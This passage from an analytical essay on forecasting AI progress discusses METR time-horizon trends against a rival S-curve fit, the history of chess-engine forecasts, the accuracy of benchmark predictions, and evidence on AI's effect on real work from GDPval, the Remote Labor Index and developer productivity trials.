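The S-shaped curves used for ECI deal with most of this by converting percentages to a scale without a maximum. METR's time horizon also has no maximum, which is why it became the main evidence in a dispute about whether AI progress is levelling off.

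### An S-curve fitted to METR's horizons

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. With $H$ for the horizon and $d$ for the release date, that means

$$\ln H = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d,$$

which is exponential growth in $H$. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania disputed this. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same 15 models:

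$$H = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the curve's steepness and position. The paper puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. If that date was right, AI had already passed its period of fastest progress.

Their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are in squared minutes, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. Comparing errors in minutes favours the S-curve, because it was fitted to minimise them, while METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

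Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models almost all the influence on the fitted curve. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks, and a curve that puts it at twice that value has a squared error of 29. A curve that misses GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by only 10% has a squared error of about 300, roughly ten times as large. Using the logarithms of the horizons instead makes the squared error for GPT-4 about 50 times the one for Codex Max.

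Measuring errors in minutes is reasonable for describing the latest models, but it makes the whole curve depend on five or six models from 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in roughly a straight line. The best-fitting S-curve puts its nearly straight middle section over those models. The noise in those points is also far larger than the difference between the two curves. The 95% interval for Codex Max, for example, runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

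### Checking the ceiling

An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The inflection point here falls around June 2025, so models released near then can be used to estimate the ceiling. On METR's original tasks, o3, released in April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. This puts the curve at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point and its ceiling at about three and a half hours.

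The S-curve proved wrong within months. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, published in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, with an interval starting at 8.5 hours. That measurement used METR's newer tasks, which gave higher values for recent models, but raising the S-curve's ceiling by 55%, the increase for GPT-5, still leaves it below five and a half hours.

METR's chart already showed a warning sign when the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.5, added in December 2025, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. That is above the ceiling, though the estimate's interval included the ceiling.

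Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, puts this S-curve first in a list of forecasts in which a trend flattens too early. The others are official projections of birth rates and solar power. The post accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will. It suggests that someone who knows nothing else about a process use Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this gives a median of seven more years of AI progress and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

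The rule depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from the change of pace in April 2024, the trend was only about two years old in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises to about 50%. That change could be an acceleration or a slowdown.

The failure of one S-curve doesn't prove that METR's exponential was right. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the newer tasks. Extrapolating from there to April 2026 gives 8.6 hours with METR's doubling time since 2019 and about 15 hours with its doubling time since 2024. These two exponential forecasts differ by almost a factor of two after less than five months. Mythos Preview's result agrees well with the 15-hour forecast and is barely consistent with the 8.6-hour one.

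Ge and colleagues aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. They said that they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. METR's explanation for not using an S-curve supports part of their argument. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling nearby.

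### A separate curve for reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, one for a language model's basic ability and one for the reasoning that developers add in later training:

$$H = \gamma_1\,B(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,R(d)\big).$$

Both $B$ and $R$ are S-curves, and $R$ counts only for reasoning models. On this account, basic ability was levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would then flatten.

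This hypothesis is more interesting than the single S-curve because it gives a cause for the flattening, and new technologies often do improve fastest soon after they appear. The evidence for the date is weak, though. The second inflection point comes more than six months after the newest model in the data, so the researchers had to estimate where the curve would bend using only data from before the bend. METR warns that small changes matter in this situation. An S-curve also has to flatten eventually, so the data could affect only when the modeled curve flattened.

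Ge and colleagues support the model with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together. Such a product first grows exponentially, then slows each time one of its parts passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. Its growth rate can never rise, because it is the sum of the parts' growth rates, each of which only falls. This simplified version therefore can't explain why METR's doubling times got shorter after 2024. The full model can, because its reasoning term is added to an existing ability and starts only when the first reasoning models appear.

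The result from April 2026 can't distinguish the two-part model from METR's exponential, since their forecasts are similar until early July. Evidence since then shows no plateau so far. The record ECI score rose from 161 in June to 174 in November, when Kinniment and colleagues still described rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. But a curve doesn't flatten immediately after its inflection point, so a few more months of data will be a better test.

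### A projection to October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's average gain of 0.55 capability units a year for three years, to October 2028. They converted the result into an estimated time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

One can reproduce both ends of the interval from the gain per year, which has its own 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Starting from GPT-5's capability of 2.65, three years of growth gives 4.00 at the lower rate and 4.66 at the higher rate. The conversion formula turns these into 2.6 and 30 weeks, if a week means 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the range is about 11 to 125 weeks. The central rate gives about 8 weeks of 168 hours, about half the published 17, which suggests that the central estimate starts from a different point.

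The interval therefore reflects only uncertainty about the slope. The calculation assumes that capability keeps rising in a straight line, although Ho and colleagues themselves found a break in April 2024. It also assumes that the conversion formula is exact. That formula comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most, but here it has to hold for tasks hundreds of times longer. Ho and colleagues add that the forecast could also fail if growth in computing power slows or if AI speeds up its own development.

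Even so, uncertainty in the slope alone makes the top of the range more than eleven times the bottom. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows elevenfold in about 14 months, so the same uncertainty looks much smaller as a date than as a horizon. This is common with exponential trends, and it explains how a forecaster can be fairly precise about when AI will reach a given mark while having little idea of what it will be able to do on a given day.

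### How to get a better estimate

The most useful check is to fit the curve without the latest scores and see how well it predicts them. Epoch AI compared eight curves this way. Ho and colleagues also tried it with data up to September 2024, and their line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were about to appear. The line's error gives some idea of how a new technique can affect a forecast's accuracy, which no interval calculated from earlier scores could have shown.

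Ge and colleagues had no such test, and they say this limits both their work and METR's. *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

Hiding tasks instead of later models improves the estimate of each model's horizon, but it doesn't test the trend across models, because release dates aren't used to estimate a horizon. METR tested its curves for individual models on groups of tasks it had left out, and the best predictions came from a simpler version that gives every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian tested their reanalysis of METR's data in a similar way.

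Forecasters should also publish the crossing dates from several curves, including any that never cross. They can combine the curves by giving the probability of a crossing by each year, since "year 9", "year 15.6" and "never" can't be averaged. With equal weight on the three curves in the invented example, the chance of a crossing is about one in three by year 12.5 and two in three by year 21. The weights are a matter of judgement, and publishing them lets readers substitute their own. Costa recommends that a dated forecast also state the version of the test, how the versions connect, the computing power each model could use and a plan for checking the forecast later.

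More scores per year narrow the interval if their errors are independent. With four scores a year instead of one, and the same noise, the interval in the example would be about 14.6 to 16.9, less than a third as wide as before. Scores from four versions of the same model wouldn't narrow it this much, nor would scores from four models that all benefited from the same lucky choice of tasks. Better tests also narrow the interval. When METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

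Adding more years improves the slope estimate most. Ten yearly scores make it almost three times as precise as five do, while doubling the number of scores within the same five years makes it only 1.4 times as precise. A longer series also gives the curves more time to diverge, and extra scores from the same few years help much less in telling them apart. Retesting old programs is therefore worthwhile for anyone who wants a long series soon.

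## How earlier forecasts of crossing dates turned out

Computer chess had most of what McCluskey's chart requires, including decades of scores on one scale and a well-measured human level, but mastering chess changed little outside chess. People also forecast when a machine would pass the world champion. In 1986 the chess player David Levy extended the trend in programs' ratings and got 1994. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Few AI forecasts over a similar period have come as close, and some have missed by decades.

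### How Elo ratings work

The Elo system rates players by their results against one another. If players A and B have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_a = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Players who do better than expected gain points, and those who do worse lose them.

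This is the same S-shaped curve that ECI uses. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program whose odds against a fixed opponent grow by the same percentage each year gains the same number of points each year.

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800 and an average player about 1500. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2500 for a grandmaster. The human record has risen slowly, from Bobby Fischer's 2785 in 1972 to Kasparov's 2851 and then Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. That rise of about 100 points equals roughly two years of machine progress.

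### The climb from 1957 to 2020

Chess programs got their early ratings by playing rated human players, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of sample computer chess systems and their equivalent ratings over time* (2005).

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 |
| 1966 | Mac Hack VI | 1243 |
| Early 1980s | Cray Blitz and Belle | over 2200 |
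| 1988 | Hitech | over 2400 |
| 1988–89 | Deep Thought | 2552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2700–2750 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2020 | Best program | 3558 |

Mac Hack's rating comes from *Computers and Chess*, a history on chess.com, and the next four rows come from Regan. The rest come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The 1957 figure is doubtful. AI Impacts took it from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and couldn't find his source. Another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, several years before anyone had written a complete chess program.

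The best chess computer rating rose steadily over the long run, by an average of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 a year from then to 2020. The pace varied more over shorter periods. It was about 56 points a year from Mac Hack to Belle's master rating in 1983, and about 20 from Deep Thought to Deep Blue. The latter figure is uncertain because Deep Blue played so few games. Regan estimated its strength in the 1997 match at 2850, give or take 190, by comparing its moves with those of a stronger, later program.

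Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, found the same roughly straight line, apart from a jump in 2008 that coincided with a jump in hardware.

Much of the climb came from computing power. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, credits mainly a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, along with a handful of good ideas. Better software also contributed. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and that most improvements were small enough to form a fairly smooth curve over several years. Many small gains from both sources could plausibly explain the straight line.

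Progress may have slowed since machines passed people, but the evidence conflicts. Regan sees the gains flattening, while the record in the table shows no slowdown by 2020. Regan's method loses precision above a rating of 3000, and ratings from games between programs don't connect properly to the human scale. Ratings may also have a ceiling. If the best program draws a fifth of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, perfect play would rate no more than about 380 points above it.

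### When did machines pass the champion?

Deep Blue won its 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points. Six games are far too few to establish that lead, since the match would have been tied if Kasparov had won one of the games he drew. Levy (1997) concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not claim that it was the strongest. AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating.

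By that standard, machines took 49 years to go from beginner to champion at chess. The last part, from master level to Deep Blue's win, took about 14 years. During that time, the Los Angeles Times' *Beating the Computer at CHESS* (1989) reported that only the hundred or so strongest players could still beat the best machines, whereas any expert could ten years earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, machines went from almost nothing to better than the human baseline in six months. The time machines spend within the human range evidently varies a great deal from test to test.

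### What people predicted about chess

The table measures each forecast against the 1997 match.

| Made in | Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | Judgement | By 1968 | 29 years too early |
| 1986 | David Levy | Trend in ratings, 1967–85 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1989 | Hans Berliner | Judgement | By 1992 | 5 years too early |
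| 1989 | 43 experts and strong players | Judgement | Mean 2005, median about 2000 | 8 and 3 years too late |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The forum post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the forecast by AI pioneers Simon and Newell. They based it on recent developments and the speed of research, but in 1958 there were no ratings to draw a trend from.

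In 1968 Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7, as Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. His longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In about 1973, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he doubted that a program would become an International Master before 2000 and dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction. The program Hitech reached the rating required for an International Master in 1988. Other experts had doubts too. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel of experts who couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

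The trend Levy extrapolated in 1986 missed by 3 years, while his own judgement in a 1989 poll, where he answered 2014, missed by 17. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion, summarises the poll and the book by Levy and Monty Newborn in which the extrapolation appears.

Two ratings are enough to roughly reproduce Levy's result. Ratings rose 56 points a year from Mac Hack to Belle, and at that pace a program that reached 2200 in 1983 would reach 2800 in about 1994. The estimate is sensitive to the date of the second rating, though. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, dates the first master rating to 1981, and using that year moves the crossing to 1990.

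Hyatt's forecast became less accurate as the event approached. In 1989 Hyatt, who had written Cray Blitz, one of the strongest chess programs of the 1980s, expected a computer champion by 2000. By 1993 he had spent two years working on how to judge whether an isolated passed pawn (a pawn with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way) would win the game or be lost. He concluded that programs needed knowledge they were far from having. He was right about the difficulty, but Deep Blue won without a general solution to such problems.

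Berliner, who built Hitech, also changed his emphasis. In early 1989 he expected a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years, according to the newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess*. A year later, Berliner and colleagues argued from experiments that looking further ahead, without better knowledge of chess, would not produce a champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team at the same university reached the opposite conclusion, calculating that looking 14 or 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, would give a rating of 3400. The strength of Deep Blue, which grew out of Hsu's work, fell between the two projections. Regan notes an earlier experiment in which each extra move of search added about 200 rating points at first, but less beyond seven moves.

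Which forecast was most accurate depends on the crossing date used. If the date is 2006, the trend forecast was 12 years early and the poll's mean was one year early. If it is 1997, the trend forecast was closer than the mean and as close as the median, even though Levy made it three years before the poll. This is a good result for such a simple method, but it doesn't show that the method is generally better than asking experts.

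### Go and the effect of a new method

In Go, the crossing came sooner than many specialists expected. In 2014 the leading program, Crazy Stone, beat a professional after being given a four-stone head start. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, then guessed that a program would beat a top professional on equal terms in perhaps ten years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

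AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves. Earlier ratings of Go programs could not show how well this would work. Grace's 2013 study found mostly incremental progress in the areas it covered, including Go, but Go programs improved suddenly three years later. Chess programs could have made a similar jump if someone had found a much better method in 1985. Levy's trend was accurate partly because chess programmers kept improving the same basic approach.

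### Legg's own forecast of human-level AI

Legg's 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, contains a much harder forecast. Legg had predicted for ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. For the post, he worked out a probability distribution that peaked at about 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

Legg had no test scores to extrapolate. He based his forecast on three reasons. He thought that computing power would soon be sufficient, that neuroscience already explained much of how the brain learns from reward, and that machine learning would find a working substitute for the cortex within about ten years. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, asked in the comments how anyone could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when other experts disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed the same research had similar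 estimates, and admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

In November 2026 Legg put the chance of reaching "Minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, before 2028 at over 50%. His central expectation has therefore barely moved in 17 years, which is rare in this field. It is still too early to call the 2009 forecast correct, because its most likely year has passed without Legg declaring success and its range runs for another ten years. The target is also loosely defined, so people could dispute a claim of success in 2027.

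The same post forecast computing power by extending a trend, and this part is easier to score. Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach $10^{18}$ operations a second by 2020. The record that year was about $4.4 \times 10^{17}$, a little under half the forecast, and a machine passed $10^{18}$ in 2022. In the 2010 talk, Legg gave a figure of $10^{20}$ within 15 years if the trend held. The fastest machine on the standard list in 2025 reached about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$, roughly 55 times less. Large clusters of AI chips had reached $10^{20}$ by then, but with less precise arithmetic. Legg's less formal argument about AI has so far held up better than the hardware trend that supported it.

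### Armstrong's collection of predictions

One successful forecaster is weak evidence when many people have made forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at a later Singularity Summit, Armstrong (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Typical pairs of predictions differed by 20 years or more. About a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to interest people but too far off to check soon.

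Legg's forecast fits that pattern, since 2025 was 16 years away in 2009. But Legg had been giving the same year since about 1999, whereas the date in the usual pattern moves later as time passes.

Armstrong also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, with no sign that the experts had an advantage. Researchers who later rechecked the data reported an error in this comparison, so the spread of the predictions is stronger evidence than the similarity between the groups. The data did not support the joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

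In the talk, Armstrong distinguished progress that needs enough people to work for long enough from progress that needs a new insight. The timing of the first kind can be estimated from past projects. For the second kind, he gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which nobody could date. Armstrong argued that many forecasters projected when computers would match the brain's processing power, which depends on sustained work, and then assumed that the necessary insights would arrive by that date. Progress in computer chess came mostly from sustained work, while AlphaGo needed more new insight.

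Expert judgement is most reliable where experts get feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI never had. Forecasts of benchmark scores are better in this respect, because forecasters usually learn the actual scores within a year or two.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7%, but the actual result was 50.3%. On the S-shaped scale that ECI uses, models improved almost four times as much as expected. The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% in 2025, so models made roughly four years of predicted progress in one year. On MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and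 the result was 67.5%.

MATH was new in 2021, so forecasters had hardly any scores from which to draw a trend. A year's forecasting went much better once there was more history. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
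| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |

The two forecasts that were clearly wrong were both too low. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, even though the best score was 2% when the survey began and rose to 24% after OpenAI announced o3.

Other forecasts for FrontierMath were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including some of Todd's own. In August 2025 Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel, but his figure for the end of 2026 was below the survey's figure for the end of 2025.

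The review gives two reasons for such errors. First, in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he treated percentage points as equal steps. On the ECI scale, going from 10% to 20% is a little more than going from 2% to 4%, and about four times as much as going from 10% to 12%. If progress is steady on that scale, a forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year will be far too low.

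The errors in Todd's review mostly go the same way:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 53% a year before that.
- Most of the panel expected METR's stricter time horizon, with 80% success, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours looked about right in October.
- Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had $100 billion by July.
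- In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, with the company's AI.

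Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, as things they promised in six months took 6 to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme when it came out in 2025, was also among the more accurate forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

Naam disagrees about that scenario in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data inside OpenAI and Google that it and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. Todd and Naam could both be right, because Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue, and a forecast can be accurate about a test but wrong about the work the test is supposed to represent.

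### Trends compared with expert judgement

Over the same period, a straight trend line was more accurate than many people's forecasts, although none of those forecasts were made on the same scale, so the comparison isn't a fair one. The line that Ho and colleagues extended from September 2024 came out only slightly low, even though every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model. They ran this test when they already knew the results, but a straight line leaves little room to adjust a forecast to fit.

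Levy's case suggests one reason why extrapolating a trend can be more accurate than asking experts. Experts know which problems they can't solve yet, and may give too little weight to progress that gets around those problems. The trend includes past progress of that kind, even if nobody could have predicted its source. Trends have this advantage only when the series is long and the method of making progress is fairly stable. The extrapolated date is too late when a new method speeds up progress, as AlphaGo and reasoning models did, and too early when growth slows, as it did for supercomputers and for chess programs just before Deep Blue.

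Moving every forecast earlier would be a mistake, because past forecasts have erred in both directions and some have held up well. The best-known chess forecasts of 1958 and early 1989 were too optimistic, while most forecasts of 2025 and 2026 were too pessimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked forecasts that 352 AI researchers had made six years earlier about 32 milestones, and judged that overall the researchers had neither underestimated nor overestimated progress.

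Forecasters are more consistently wrong about how much they know. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers to answer various questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure were right. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

These cases can't show how often extrapolation succeeds. Chess is famous partly because machines did pass the champion, and a trend that stalled would have left no crossing date to check. Todd's many examples overlap in time, so one burst of progress could have made nearly all of them too low. An unbiased record would start from every forecast, in many fields, made before the outcome was known. A listener at Armstrong's talk suggested comparing AI predictions with predictions about other problems that people eventually solved. Armstrong agreed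 it was a good idea but had no convenient collection of such predictions.

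## Field evidence on test scores and effects in the world

McCluskey's forecast was meant to estimate when AI would have a major impact, and even an accurate crossing date would not establish that. When machines passed humans at chess, there was almost no effect outside the game. Researchers now have better evidence for other kinds of work because they have begun to test models on tasks people are paid to do and to measure what happens when workers use AI.

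### From a high score to a large effect

A high score will lead to a large effect only if several other things are true:

- The test covers the skills that the work needs.
- The system is reliable enough that people can use its output without redoing it.
- It is cheaper than the alternative.
- Organisations adopt it and change how they work.
- The tasks that AI can't do don't hold up the rest.

The last condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose AI does a share $p$ of a job's hours $s$ times faster, and the remaining hours take as long as before. The speed-up for the whole job is

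$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If AI speeds up the tasks that take 80% of a job's hours tenfold, the job takes $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$ of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Doing those tasks instantly would only raise the speed-up to 5. Speeding up tasks that take 90% of the hours tenfold would raise it to 5.3. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs that can only partly run in parallel.

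The formula assumes that people keep doing the job the same way. If they drop some of the slow tasks or take on more of the fast ones, the gain in value could be larger than the formula's estimate.

### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval from the work of 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced a finished piece of work for each. Other experts then compared the human's work with a model's, without labels. (The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

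*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Three people judge each AI attempt, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
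| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in 2026 | 84.9% (April) | 15.8% (July) |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The 2026 scores come from OpenAI and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both tests count ties as successes.

The date when machines pass human level depends on which sample of paid work is used to test them. On GDPval, they have already passed it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that by February the best model won 60% of its comparisons with human work and tied 14%. GPT-5.5 did even better on GDPval two months later, yet it completed about one freelance project in sixteen.

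The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by human working time, models did no worse on the longer ones. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder for models, so it can't be applied to this kind of work.

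The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also overstates the improvement in the models themselves. At launch, they had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, at least $50, better software and a second AI agent to criticise their work. The sample is small, so the 15.8% score (38 of 240 projects) has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way. Both scores count every project equally, whatever it pays. The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

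Both tests are cleaner than real work, because the brief contains everything the model needs and there are no colleagues to consult or clients who change their minds. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. They also counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. If digital tasks also take up 60% of the hours in an occupation at that threshold, the work could get done at most 2.5 times faster, even if AI did all of those tasks instantly. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

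A more direct test is to give models an organisation's own work. Epoch AI, which runs the ECI, did this with six models in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on the ECI. This is only one research organisation's standard, but the result suggests that a model can top a general index without working at the level of a competent colleague.

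### Reliability and price

An 85% success rate is only useful if finding the other 15% doesn't take too long. Suppose a task takes an expert $H$ hours, checking the AI's version takes $r$ hours, and the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever the check fails. With a success rate of $p$, the average time is

$$r + (1-p)H.$$

Checking the output of a seven-hour task might take an hour, roughly the time GDPval's graders needed for each comparison. At the launch score of 47.6%, the expert would then spend an average of 4.7 hours per task, a speed-up of 1.5. At 84.9%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 3.4. If checking takes three hours, the speed-up at 84.9% falls to 1.7. For a 29-hour freelance project with a success rate of 15.8%, an hour of checking leaves a speed-up of only about 1.1. These estimates optimistically assume that the expert catches every failure.

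The scoring rule also affects how close to human level a model appears. On Agents' Last Exam, a test with 122 public tasks from many industries, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. A legal test described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) is stricter, because an assignment scores zero if it contains an invented citation or other serious factual error. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15% of those assignments and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 7.2%.

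A chart of the best program each year also leaves out its price. A table in Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 72.8% on Agents' Last Exam at about $60 a task, and GPT-6.2 Sol 73% at $1.32. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and Fable's score leaves out nine tasks. Still, a 45-fold difference in price can decide whether a business uses a model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the cost of Fable 5.2 already isn't justified for many tasks. For such tasks, the important date is when a cheap model reaches the required level, and on Agents' Last Exam GPT-6.2 Sol matched Fable 5.2 only weeks later.

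### Trials with software developers

Tests like GDPval compare AI with people, but most workers use AI as a tool. A randomised trial can measure how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

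METR's time horizon was rising quickly during the same months. One likely reason for the contrast is that the horizon compares models with contractors new to the code, while the developers in the trial were experts on theirs. A developer who already knows where a fault must be gains less from help. The trial provides little evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or later models.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% sooner with AI, with an interval from 38% sooner to 9% later. The 47 newcomers finished 4% sooner, with an interval from 15% sooner to 9% later. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

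METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers wouldn't take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

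Future trials may have the same problem, because fewer people will agree to work without a tool as it becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it, but this would deter even more of the keenest AI users.

### Bottlenecks in science

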